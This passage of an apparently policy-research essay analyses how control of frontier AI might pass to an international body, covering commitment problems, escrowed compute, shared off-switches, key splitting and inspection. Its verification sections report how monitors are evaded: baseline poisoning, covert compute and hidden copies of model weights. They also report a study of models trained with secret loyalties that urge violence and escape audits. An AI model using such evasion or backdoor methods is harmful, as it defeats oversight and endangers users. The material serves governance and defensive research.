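The other route is for countries outside the two leading powers to build their own frontier AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls these countries "bridge powers". It argues that they must otherwise either depend on foreign systems that their makers can cut off or fall behind without them. The American export-control order of June 2026 was an example of the danger of such dependence.

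The members would pool compute, researchers and data at a few main sites and license the resulting models. Appointed managers would run the project under the members' supervision, though the blueprint doesn't specify voting rules. American and Chinese developers would continue their own work, so the project would add another competitor to the race. According to the blueprint, it would still give members more leverage in negotiations over global rules, and a responsible project would attract researchers, which would push other developers to behave better.

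Catching up would be difficult. By the blueprint's count, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States. The European Union plans five centres with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Together, the five centres would have less than a third as many chips as OpenAI had H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, although newer chips would each count as more than one H100. The blueprint also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people with long careers in America who may not want to leave.

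The proposal relies more on better methods than on equal spending, but by the summer of 2026 no such country had caught up. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) still treats the United States and China as the only places where companies develop frontier models. Money alone does not end a country's dependence on others. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United Arab Emirates has deployed about $148 billion since 2024 and still depends on American chips and export conditions.

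| Proposal | What starts it | Who moves first | What moves | Who votes | Other projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues: MAGIC | National bans on large training runs | The US and a few other countries | Authority over training; the consortium builds its own models and recruits staff | No rule | Illegal above the limit |
| Belfield: allied partnership | Costs too high for companies | The US and its allies | New compute and weights, under American direction | The US decides; allies advise | Join, or wait for chips |
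| Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | A change in political opinion | A bloc of allies, then the US | New weights, compute and ownership; authority over large runs | Countries, by shares | Members need permission; others risk losing trade |
| Scher and colleagues: halt | Leaders' fear of superintelligence | The US and China | Authority over training and research; supervision of compute | The US and China, by consensus | Stop everywhere |
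| Bostrom: open investment | Nothing further | Companies and their host government | Part of the ownership | Shareholders | Continue, or merge into one |
| Abecassis and colleagues: bridge powers | Fear of dependence | Countries other than the US and China | Nothing from existing developers | No rule | Continue |

### Objections and replies

Bostrom doubts that an international organisation could run a competitive AGI project, because many such organisations are slow and none currently runs an AGI project. To address this, MacAskill would limit the partners' influence to the major decisions. But these include when to deploy a model, and leading companies release new models several times a year, so the partners could have to vote often. They could avoid this by agreeing on a standard for deployment and letting the managers apply it.

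More partners also mean more people who could leak secrets. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, though he adds that several of the other spies were American. He would keep every cluster in the United States under American guard, which would leave the allies with little protection if the United States broke its promises. MacAskill would put half of the compute abroad so that the US government could not easily take over the project, but this would give thieves more sites to attack.

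A single project would also concentrate power. Belfield concedes that his partnership might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one, and he wants Congress and the courts to supervise it. MacAskill argues that partners would insist on checks because each would fear the others. The plan by Scher and colleagues could also enable surveillance and abuse, but they reply that on the present course between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. The alternatives may be worse, but these arguments don't show that the checks would hold. Another paper in Forethought's series suggests a narrower monopoly, in which the international project would control only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI that does AI research, and companies could develop the rest. MacAskill is unsure whether this is technically possible.

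There may not be enough time for any of the treaties. Belfield writes that his institutions could take years or decades to build, and his partnership would need a pilot and at least one larger round before absorbing other projects. Scher and colleagues cite 2025 forecasts with median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI that can automate AI research, but argue that governments could take the first steps, such as tracking chips and setting up hotlines, without agreeing on the rest. To save time, MacAskill relies on a small founding group and temporary terms, as Intelsat did. Bostrom's model has an advantage here because the companies and property law it relies on already exist.

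Rising training costs set another deadline. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, after which governments would struggle to pay for one several times larger. Abecassis and colleagues project only $6.6 billion for the leading run in 2028 and $20.6 billion for the leading cluster. If the lower figures are right, a group of middle-sized countries could afford to compete without the United States, which hardly anyone could do at the cost MacAskill expects.

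Washington might still see no reason to agree. MacAskill answers that partners would share the cost, contribute researchers and guarantee chip supplies. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China, close their markets or build a rival project like the one Abecassis and colleagues propose. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and fear becoming powerless. He also argues that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. That argument weakens with each protection the partners add, including the founders' rule.

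## Why a leading country may refuse to give up control

Allies want protections in these plans because they fear that the United States will take their money, chips and researchers and later ignore them. The United States similarly fears that once other countries have the weights and the data centres, they may not give it the votes and income they promised. A deal can therefore fail even when every government would be better off with it. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this commitment problem in 1946. Political scientists have studied it mainly as a cause of war.

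### When power shifts too fast for a bargain

War is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why governments fail to reach one. They may hide their strength and bluff about it, or they may see a settlement but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

He illustrates the lack of trust with two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. A merchant who is cheated can refuse to deal with the cheat again, but a gunslinger who is shot dead has no chance to retaliate.

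Fearon's account of 1914 is closer to a handoff. Austria-Hungary and Germany feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have gained by promising not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed it, because a stronger Russia would have had good reason to break the promise. In cases like this, the weakening side fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

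Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows when such a shift makes a bargain impossible. Suppose two states share benefits worth 100. If they fought now, the rising state could expect to secure 30 and the declining state 50, and the fighting would destroy the other 20. If the rising state could secure 60 after the shift, it would not settle for less, so it can credibly offer its rival only 40. The declining state would rather fight now for 50. If the rising state could secure only 45 after the shift, it could offer 55, and the bargain would hold.

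Powell's condition is that a bargain fails when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

B is the total benefit, M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining states could get by fighting, t is the current period, and δ is a number just below 1 that makes later benefits count slightly less. The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is the surplus from peace. In the example, 60 − 30 is more than 20, but 45 − 30 is not.

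In a handoff, the deal itself moves power from the leading country to the body that receives control. The leader can protect itself by refusing the deal, so it doesn't need to fight.

### What the leader needs to believe

A small model shows how much trust a handoff requires. The leader gets K by keeping control. If it hands control over, it gets S if the new body honours the deal, and L if the body does not, for example because the other members shut it out. Let K = 70, S = 100 and L = 10, and let *q* be the probability that the body honours the deal. Handing over is then worth 100*q* + 10(1 − *q*) on average, which is at least 70 only if *q* is at least two thirds. In general, handing over pays when

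*q* ≥ (K − L) / (S − L).

A leader who thought the others were 60 per cent likely to keep the deal would expect 64 from accepting and would refuse. A safeguard that raised L to 40 would lower the threshold to one half, and the leader would accept. Raising S to 130 or lowering K to 55 would also lower it to one half. But if the leader expected its lead to grow, so that K was 90, it would have to be 89 per cent sure that the others would keep the deal.

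These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. Officials would probably disagree most about K. Zaidi and Dafoe give a reason for K to stay high. A country that can certainly retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which a state stops benefiting from more AI.

Keeping control also carries risks. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanently staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". The dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe, an attack by a rival and loss of control over the AI, would also lower K, the value of keeping control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives two reasons to doubt that a rival would attack: officials may dismiss the threat from AI as science fiction, and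 the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model to show that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a superpower's own interest. That paper is about halting development, but a leader who believed racing was that dangerous would also value keeping control less.

### Why partners doubt the leader

The same arithmetic applies to an ally that doubts whether the leader will give up control. Suppose the ally gets 30 by staying out, 60 if it joins and the leader keeps its word, and 10 if it contributes money and chips and the leader then goes on alone. It should join only if it thinks the leader is at least 40 per cent likely to keep the deal.

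Protecting one side can make the other less willing to sign. If the leader kept a spare copy of the weights, secretly or openly, its L might rise from 10 to 40. But it could then lose less by leaving the deal, so the ally would have less reason to trust it. If the ally also expected 0 instead of 10 after a betrayal, its threshold would rise to 50 per cent. A better safeguard would penalise whichever side broke the deal.

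In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. The two main difficulties they identify would also affect allies. A country that AI had made far stronger might care much less about its reputation, and a penalty that looks large today might look trivial beside its new wealth. Its leaders might also change, or the same leaders might change their minds once they could dominate everyone else.

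Spending a lot of money to prove its good intentions would not help a leading country much. Patell and Guest point out that a government planning to cheat would pay as readily as an honest one, since it would have more to gain from being trusted. Only a penalty for breaking the promise would deter cheating. But partners may not need complete reassurance if they doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or expect to catch up before the promise stops holding.

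### Why small steps help, and when they stop helping

Dividing the handoff into ten equal steps doesn't change how sure the leader must be, at each step, that its partners will cooperate. In the example, the first step would put 6 at risk for a gain of 3, so the threshold would still be two thirds. But small steps make the partners more likely to cooperate, because a partner that cheated after the first step would gain little and lose the benefits of the other nine. The leader would also learn something about its partners at each step.

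Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states that repeatedly divide territory, where the land each holds affects its chance of winning a war. He found that they avoid war as long as a little more land changes the odds only a little, because one side can always make a demand small enough for the other to accept, even though giving up land strengthens its rival. But if land adds a great deal to military strength, the weaker state can peacefully lose almost everything.

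Peace can break down when gaining a single piece of land, such as the far bank of a river, abruptly changes a state's odds of winning a war. The state that gains the land can't credibly promise not to use its new strength, so the other may fight rather than give it up. Powell found that the change in odds has to be fairly large if war destroys a fixed share of what the states are fighting over. If war destroys a fifth, the land must raise the gaining state's chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

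The equivalent in AI is the step after which one side can go on alone. Partners who see test results or training plans gain little that they could use without the leader. But if they already have enough chips, receiving the weights of a model that can do AI research might make them independent. Suppose this is the seventh step, and the first six have already raised the leader from 70 to 88. It will reach 100 if the partners stay and fall to 10 if they leave. It now has to be 87 per cent sure that they will stay, so it may prefer to stop at step six. If the gains came only at the end, the leader would still be at 70 and would need to be only two thirds sure, as at the start.

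A leader can also become independent of its partners, for instance when it has received enough chips to do without their next delivery. Negotiators would have to identify the points where this could happen in advance and put their strongest guarantees there. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the parties take turns putting binding restrictions on small batches of their chips, so that each risks only a little at a time. Model weights are harder to divide, because a partner can't use the model until it has the whole file.

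### Votes, income and renegotiation dates

Thomas Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, argues that a rising state can avoid the commitment problem by giving up some of its future strength in advance, as states have done by limiting their missiles and pulling troops back from borders. In his basic model, such bargaining always prevents war, however large the coming shift in power. He adds that third parties, domestic politics and resources with more than military value can hinder such bargains. AI chips raise all of these difficulties. If the United States gave up chips to reassure its allies, it would also lose income and be weaker against China.

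A supermajority rule, like the one in MacAskill's plan, doesn't limit anyone's strength in this way. A government that holds the chips and the weights can ignore a vote, so the rule restrains only governments that want to obey it. It still makes a breach obvious. If the United States released a model after losing a vote, it could hardly claim a misunderstanding.

A share in the income gives each member something to lose by leaving. A percentage would work better than a fixed sum because it would grow with the industry. But the country that broke the deal might also control the business that paid the income. If the American government seized the project's data centres, for example, its partners would be left with claims against that same government.

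Intelsat's deadline for negotiating permanent terms worked with a leading country that expected its lead to shrink. MacAskill's deadline could fall five years after AGI, when the leader might need nobody's help. Partners would be safer with a deadline that falls before the leader can do without them. Governments that are unsure of winning have a reason to accept limits on the winner, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that some solutions are available only while nobody knows who will gain power from AGI.

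### Data centres in several countries

Under Forethought's plan, compute placed outside the United States would work as a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the owner loses if it breaks a promise. Patell and Guest describe a similar arrangement, in which the United States would house many of its chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

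With an ordinary deposit, the United States could wait until it had its money back and then cheat. It could use the chips where they were, without bringing them home.

MacAskill would put half of the compute abroad, but that may be too little. If the project's training runs were three to ten times larger than any others, and the size of a run were proportional to the number of chips, the American half alone could support a run 1.5 to five times larger than the others. The United States could then lose every chip abroad and still be ahead. Its partners would therefore need to hold a larger share, which the United States would be less likely to accept.

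A powerful country might also recover the chips by force. Patell and Guest answer that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an American attack on someone else, so the United States would have to strike both places at once. But a host could seize the chips even if nobody had broken a promise. The leader therefore has to trust each host, which is the problem the arrangement was meant to solve.

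### Shared off-switches

The off-switches that MacAskill would give the founders could not rely on sending a chip an order to stop, because the chip's owner could block the order. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that the only reliable method is to make the chip stop unless it keeps receiving permission, as in one design that Belfield describes. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), this permission is a licence for a fixed amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or slows until the operator gets a new licence.

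If each licence lasted about 30 days, a government that seized a data centre just after a renewal could run it for about a month. With a one-day licence, it would have only hours, but a broken connection or a minor quarrel could cut off everyone who relied on the project's models.

The founders would also have to decide how many of them could stop the project. If one were enough, New Zealand could halt American research, and a hostile intelligence service would need to compromise only the weakest of nine governments. If each licence needed six approvals, any four founders could stop the project, but the United States could not stop it alone, even in an emergency. The founders could instead let any one of them order a short pause and require four for a longer one.

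Chips would need new circuits for this. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. It leaves approval by several independent parties to future work, and warns that new chips take years to design and manufacture and that replacing old ones takes even longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes off-switches built into hardware as largely theoretical. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's access, but a government that had seized their data centres could order them not to.

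### Splitting a key

MacAskill would let the founders unlock the project's encrypted weights only if two thirds of them agreed. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a technique called secret sharing, which divides such a number among several people.

Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three governments should be able to recover it. Whoever divides the key picks a random number, in this case 3, and uses the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The governments receive these shares:

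- Government 1 gets *f*(1) = 10.
- Government 2 gets *f*(2) = 13, which leaves 2.
- Government 3 gets *f*(3) = 16, which leaves 5.

Two points determine a line, so any two governments can recover the key. Governments 1 and 2 see the line go from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from 10 gives 10 − 3 = 7, the key. Governments 2 and 3 see a change of 3, and going back two steps from 2 gives −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. Governments 1 and 3 see a change of −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps. That is 3 per step, so they also get 7.

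One government can't learn anything about the key from its share alone. If its share is 10, the key could be 7 and the line's slope 3, or the key could be 0 and the slope 10, and every other number from 0 to 10 is equally possible. Real systems use enormous numbers, and a system that requires six of nine founders uses a curve determined by six points.

Under a six-of-nine rule, the United States would need five other founders to unlock the weights and could not stop six others from unlocking them. If it objected, the founders could split the key into two pieces, both needed to unlock the weights, then give one to the United States and divide the other among the remaining eight.

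Secret sharing protects the weights while they are stored, but they have to be readable on the chips that run them. Once enough founders have unlocked the model, a readable copy exists on machines in some country's territory. Chips that decrypt the weights only inside sealed circuits would make copying harder, but the host state could still seize the building, and its engineers would then have plenty of time to try to extract the weights. If the model was already running, the state might not need to copy it. Licences that expired quickly and covered only approved weights would limit how long the state could use the model, but it could still try to train another with the project's know-how and any chips that worked.

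Developers could also train a model to refuse to help a government violate other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest consider this option but note that nobody can yet make refusals reliable. Anyone with the model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away, and a model that refuses might still help build a successor that would comply.

### Obstacles at home

The model treats the leading country as if it were one person, but the party in power may gain from a choice that is worse for the country. Powell shows how this can lead a government to choose war over a better settlement, and the same reasoning applies to a handoff. Suppose the party in office enjoys four fifths of the country's benefits and the opposition one fifth. Keeping control is worth 70 to the country and gives the party a 90 per cent chance of staying in office. Handing over is certain to be worth 100 to the country,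 but voters dislike it, and the party's chance falls to 40 per cent. The party's expected benefit is 51.8 if it keeps control and 44 if it hands over, so it will refuse to hand over even though there is no risk that the partners will cheat.

An American treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 senators can block it. Congress can also override a treaty in domestic law with a later statute, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress.

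A legislature can also make a promise more believable. Patell and Guest suggest requiring presidents to consult Congress before using force, which might discourage a raid on chips held abroad. Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack with AI-built weapons, which could be over in hours and involve no soldiers.

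Investors may also resist, partly because companies' shares in a project like MacAskill's would carry no votes. The prospect of a handoff could reduce investment, because people invest less when someone else may later decide how to divide the gains. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Governments could reduce it by fixing investors' compensation or share of the income early.

A ten-year handoff would span at least two American presidential elections. Each new administration could reconsider the deal, and if the country's lead had grown, it would have a stronger reason to leave. Partners therefore have to consider what an unsympathetic successor could do, even if the current president is sincere. Patell and Guest recommend regular talks and the appointment of officials with a record of restraint, though they admit that officials may behave differently once their country is much more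 powerful. A president who wanted the handoff to last might try, before leaving office, to complete the steps that are hardest to undo. Those steps would also be the riskiest for the United States, so they would probably meet the strongest opposition in Congress.

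## Checking that a transfer of control is real and complete

A president who hurried to finish a handoff before leaving office would have to convince other governments that it had really happened. Deposits, licences and penalties protect the parties only if someone notices when a party cheats.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, checks whether a country's declaration is correct, meaning that what it declared is true, and complete, meaning that it left nothing out. Inspectors can check correctness by going to a declared site and measuring what is there. To check completeness, they have to look for things the country didn't declare, and finding nothing doesn't prove that nothing was left out.

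In a handoff of frontier AI, inspectors would have to establish that:

- the company delivered the models it declared;
- it kept no copy of them;
- no undeclared data centre could run those models or train comparable ones;
- the models have no hidden loyalty to their former owner;
- the new body really makes the decisions.

The delivered models are the easiest to check. Inspectors could save answers from the company's public service before the handoff, then put the same questions to the delivered weights and compare the results. Small rounding differences usually make such answers diverge, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that most Nvidia systems can reproduce an answer exactly if the operator has recorded a few details of how it ran the model. A match would prove that the company had delivered the model it was selling, but not whether it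 also had a stronger model that it had never released.

### What nuclear inspectors found in South Africa and North Korea

South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before inspectors arrived. It had built six bombs and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990. By September 1991 technicians had melted down the enriched uranium, and an inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect that month. In October the country declared the uranium but not the bombs.

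A year later the inspectors reported no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but their figures for uranium-235 at two enrichment plants did not add up. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993, a day after officials finished destroying the design documents.

The inspectors relied heavily on arithmetic to estimate how much bomb material the plant had made, because uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must come out in the product or the waste, or remain in the equipment. They read thousands of operating records from the smaller plant and learned of chemical losses peculiar to its design. The gap between their estimate and South Africa's declaration shrank until normal measurement error could explain it. In the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), they judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have produced about as much as South Africa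 had declared. By then they had made 22 trips, interviewed the programme's leading staff, visited places that were not on the government's list and watched workers fill two test shafts with sand and concrete.

This success depended on South Africa's cooperation and its records. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, because staff had regarded it as ordinary metal. The inspectors could say only that they had no indication that a substantial amount was missing. They also could not confirm that officials had destroyed every copy of the bomb drawings. That mattered less because the drawings were of little use without enriched uranium, which the inspectors had accounted for. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, notes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that the agency's statement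 for 2010 was the first to report no sign of undeclared nuclear activity in the country.

North Korea declared in May 1992 that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium from spent reactor fuel on one occasion, in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, which suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown them. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that the samples were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but could not show whether grams or kilograms were missing.

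Satellite photographs then helped the inspectors decide where to look. Officials had let them into what appeared to be a one-storey building, but earlier pictures showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. At another site, workers had covered what looked like a waste store with earth and planted trees on it. North Korea refused access to both places and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board declared the country in breach of its inspection agreement, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The inspectors had shown that North Korea's declaration was false, but they had not found what it left out.

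### Why a kept copy is the hardest thing to find

Separating one kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, according to Blix. Copying a model uses up no material and leaves no waste, so inspectors could not detect a copy by comparing inputs and outputs.

Copying the weights is also quick. A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, takes up one terabyte (8 trillion bits) if each parameter needs one byte. A network link that carries 10 billion bits a second would move it in about 13 minutes, and the copy would fit on a pocket-sized drive. An employee could make a copy months before the handoff, when no inspector was watching.

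Watching the company delete its files would not show that no copies remained. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which concerns the removal of training data, points out that deleting data from one store does not show that it is gone from backups and other copies. Once inspectors controlled a data centre, they could limit its outgoing traffic, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends as a defence against theft, but this would not reveal a copy made earlier. Splitting the key to the weights among several governments would not help either, because it would protect only the encrypted file.

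Inspectors can do more about the compute needed to run a copy of a model than about the copy itself. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold a one-terabyte model. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would require monitoring only above the equivalent of 16 H100s, so someone who kept a copy of that size could run it without crossing the limit.

A cluster that small could serve only a few users at a time. A former owner who wanted to sell access, run many thousands of AI agents or train a successor would need far more chips, which would be easier to detect. But a few copies running for weeks might be enough to find flaws in a rival's software. Limits on compute therefore protect better against a company trying to resume its business than against a government seeking a secret weapon.

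### Checking what known chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking declared uses of compute from searching for undeclared ones. It describes six sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure power and similar signals, protected informants, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. But a determined state could probably get around the chip features and traffic-reading devices until researchers have built and tested much better ones.

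A register of chips would show inspectors where to look. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity, recording every transfer, and using random audits to confirm that chips are where their owners say. New chips would be easier to register because only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need.

A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted computer sends it a question that only that chip can answer and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Location checks would help catch smuggling, but they could not show what a chip was computing.

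Scher and colleagues propose keeping inspectors in large data centres at all times, much as American slaughterhouses may operate only when government meat inspectors are present. If the inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

Sensors might reduce the need for inspectors. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the current while the chip answered users' requests or sat idle, and programmed a monitor to flag anything that looked different. He then hid 188 short bursts of training among the permitted work. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

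Earlier monitors learned from examples of both training and permitted work. Kimpson reports that two of them reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy but did much worse against some disguises their designers had not anticipated. One caught only 43 per cent of the training hidden by a particular disguise. Kimpson's monitor needs no examples of cheating, but it does need an honest recording of permitted work. Adding 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recording used to set its alarm level left it unable to detect the best-disguised training. The monitor raised no extra alarms that might have warned the inspectors, and it still caught undisguised training, so it would have seemed to work in a simple test.

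Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording, because the check would depend on it as the South African inspection depended on plant records. The test also used only one chip and a very small model. If each chip in a 100,000-chip data centre produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to monitor a sample of chips or require several alarms before investigating.

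Power readings are much weaker evidence of how much computing a machine has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips and calculated the most work that an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. In the worst case, it was 116 per cent of what the machine could do at its declared settings. The figure can exceed 100 because chips run faster when their arithmetic is less precise. It fell to 5.9 per cent when inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose other strict conditions. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that would still equal 5,900 chips working full time.

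Inspectors might also compare a developer's computing capacity over several years with the training runs it declared, as the IAEA compared uranium going in with uranium coming out. A large gap could point to a model the company had not handed over. But nobody installed trusted sensors during those years, so the comparison would depend on the company's own logs, its electricity bills and its cloud provider's records.

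Cryptographic proof that a chip ran only a particular program would be better evidence. Some chips can already certify which model generated an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that cloud companies offer this only in part, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document such a service. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges that proofs covering a whole training run still need research before inspectors could rely on them.

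### Searching for hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that the search for hidden chips is the weakest part of enforcement. Using Epoch AI's data, they count 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. They think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. It is harder to find out where a chip is than who owns it. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, although it had looked only for the largest sites.

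Satellites can usually find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is conspicuous. In one test, an image classifier found every site above that size but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s uses cooling units like those on a supermarket or hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers placing the equivalent of 100,000 H100s on the seabed, which is technically possible but very demanding. Disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier. A state could also divide one training run among several small sites (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025).

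Whether a hidden site matters depends on how much training computation the agreement allows. Suppose an H100 achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, about 40 per cent of its peak. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ operations in three days, and a cluster of 1,000 would reach it in a month. The larger cluster would need eight years to reach the limit of 10²⁷ in MacAskill's plan. But if better methods keep cutting the computation needed by a factor of three each year, then after two years that cluster could train an equally capable model in 11 months, with a ninth of the computation. Satellites alone are therefore not enough to enforce the 10²⁴ limit, and as methods improved they would no longer be enough to enforce the 10²⁷ limit.

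Informants would be more useful for finding a hidden data centre than a secretly kept copy of a model, because a large site needs builders, electricians, suppliers and operators, any of whom might talk, while one person can copy a file. Baker and colleagues consider informant and interview programmes the simplest measures to start, but doubt they would work well if the people involved were few and loyal. Informants would need a way to report to someone outside the government they were accusing, and often somewhere safe for their families to live.

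### Hidden loyalties

A company could hand over every copy of a model and still benefit if it had secretly trained the model to favour its interests. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find such a loyalty. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to encourage users with extreme views to commit violence or sabotage when this would help a particular politician. The models did so in about 70 per cent of conversations that met these conditions, but almost never when the beneficiary was another politician or the user lacked such views.

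Auditors who could only question the models found nothing with fixed prompts, even when they knew which kind of user would trigger the behaviour. When they knew which politician the models were loyal to, their best method exposed the loyalty in 17 per cent of attempts. Without the politician's name, an automated auditor that held longer conversations could not reliably distinguish the altered models from normal ones.

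In a handoff, inspectors would at least know to suspect the former owner. But the best result for any method on any of the models was 17 per cent, and the former owner could choose a less obvious beneficiary, such as a subsidiary.

Training data offered better evidence. An AI monitor reading samples of it identified harmful examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though it also flagged more harmless ones at that level. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective in a model, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the weights and training data. A handoff agreement should therefore require the company to deliver its training data and records along with the weights.

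The company could leave out the incriminating examples, so this check also works only if the declared data is complete. Inspectors could repeat part of the training to see whether that data produced the delivered weights, but repeating all of it would cost as much as building the model again. The new body could train its next model itself, on data it had collected and checked, so that it no longer relied on the old owner's records. Until then, it would have to keep the inherited models away from work in which a hidden loyalty could do serious damage, such as guarding the project's own computers.

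### Who really makes the decisions

Authority leaves no physical evidence, so inspectors would have to look at how people behave. France told the European Court that Euratom's Supply Agency had never rejected a contract. A new AI body that had never refused a release or stopped a training run might be equally powerless, or its managers might have proposed nothing objectionable.

The body could test its authority by ordering an unannounced pause. Idle chips are easy to detect with power sensors, so inspectors would know within minutes whether the operators had obeyed. Inspectors could also interview managers separately about a recent decision, asking who had seen the plans first and whose objections had changed them. If the operators still worked for the former owner, inspectors would want to know who set their pay and who could dismiss them.

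A pause in peacetime would not prove that the operators would pause again during a war, when their own government might order them to continue. A technical lock that blocked any training run unless several governments approved it would be stronger, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that nobody had built a prototype.

### What inspectors could certify

With full cooperation, inspectors could probably certify that the company had delivered the models it was selling, that samples of the work in known data centres matched the declarations, and that operators had obeyed an order to stop. They could also say they had found no sign of a very large hidden data centre. About copies and secret loyalties, they could report only that they had found no indication of any, which is the wording the IAEA used about parts of South Africa's programme.

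Negotiators would do better to assume that someone has kept a copy of the old models and write terms that still work if so. The new body would need enough compute to keep its own models well ahead of the old ones, which would make a kept copy less valuable each month. It would also need to fix the software weaknesses that an old model could exploit. Inspectors should begin recording what chips are doing before the formal transfer, because it is easiest to make a copy or start a secret training run before monitoring begins.

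The agreement could also make it easier for a company or government to admit that it had kept a copy of the model. South Africa corrected its account 17 months after its first nuclear declaration, and other countries responded with further inspections instead of punishment. A company or government might surrender its copy during a fixed amnesty period if the penalty for admitting it later were much heavier. Inspectors would still have to take its word that it had no other copy.

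## Theft, seizure and loss of control during a transfer

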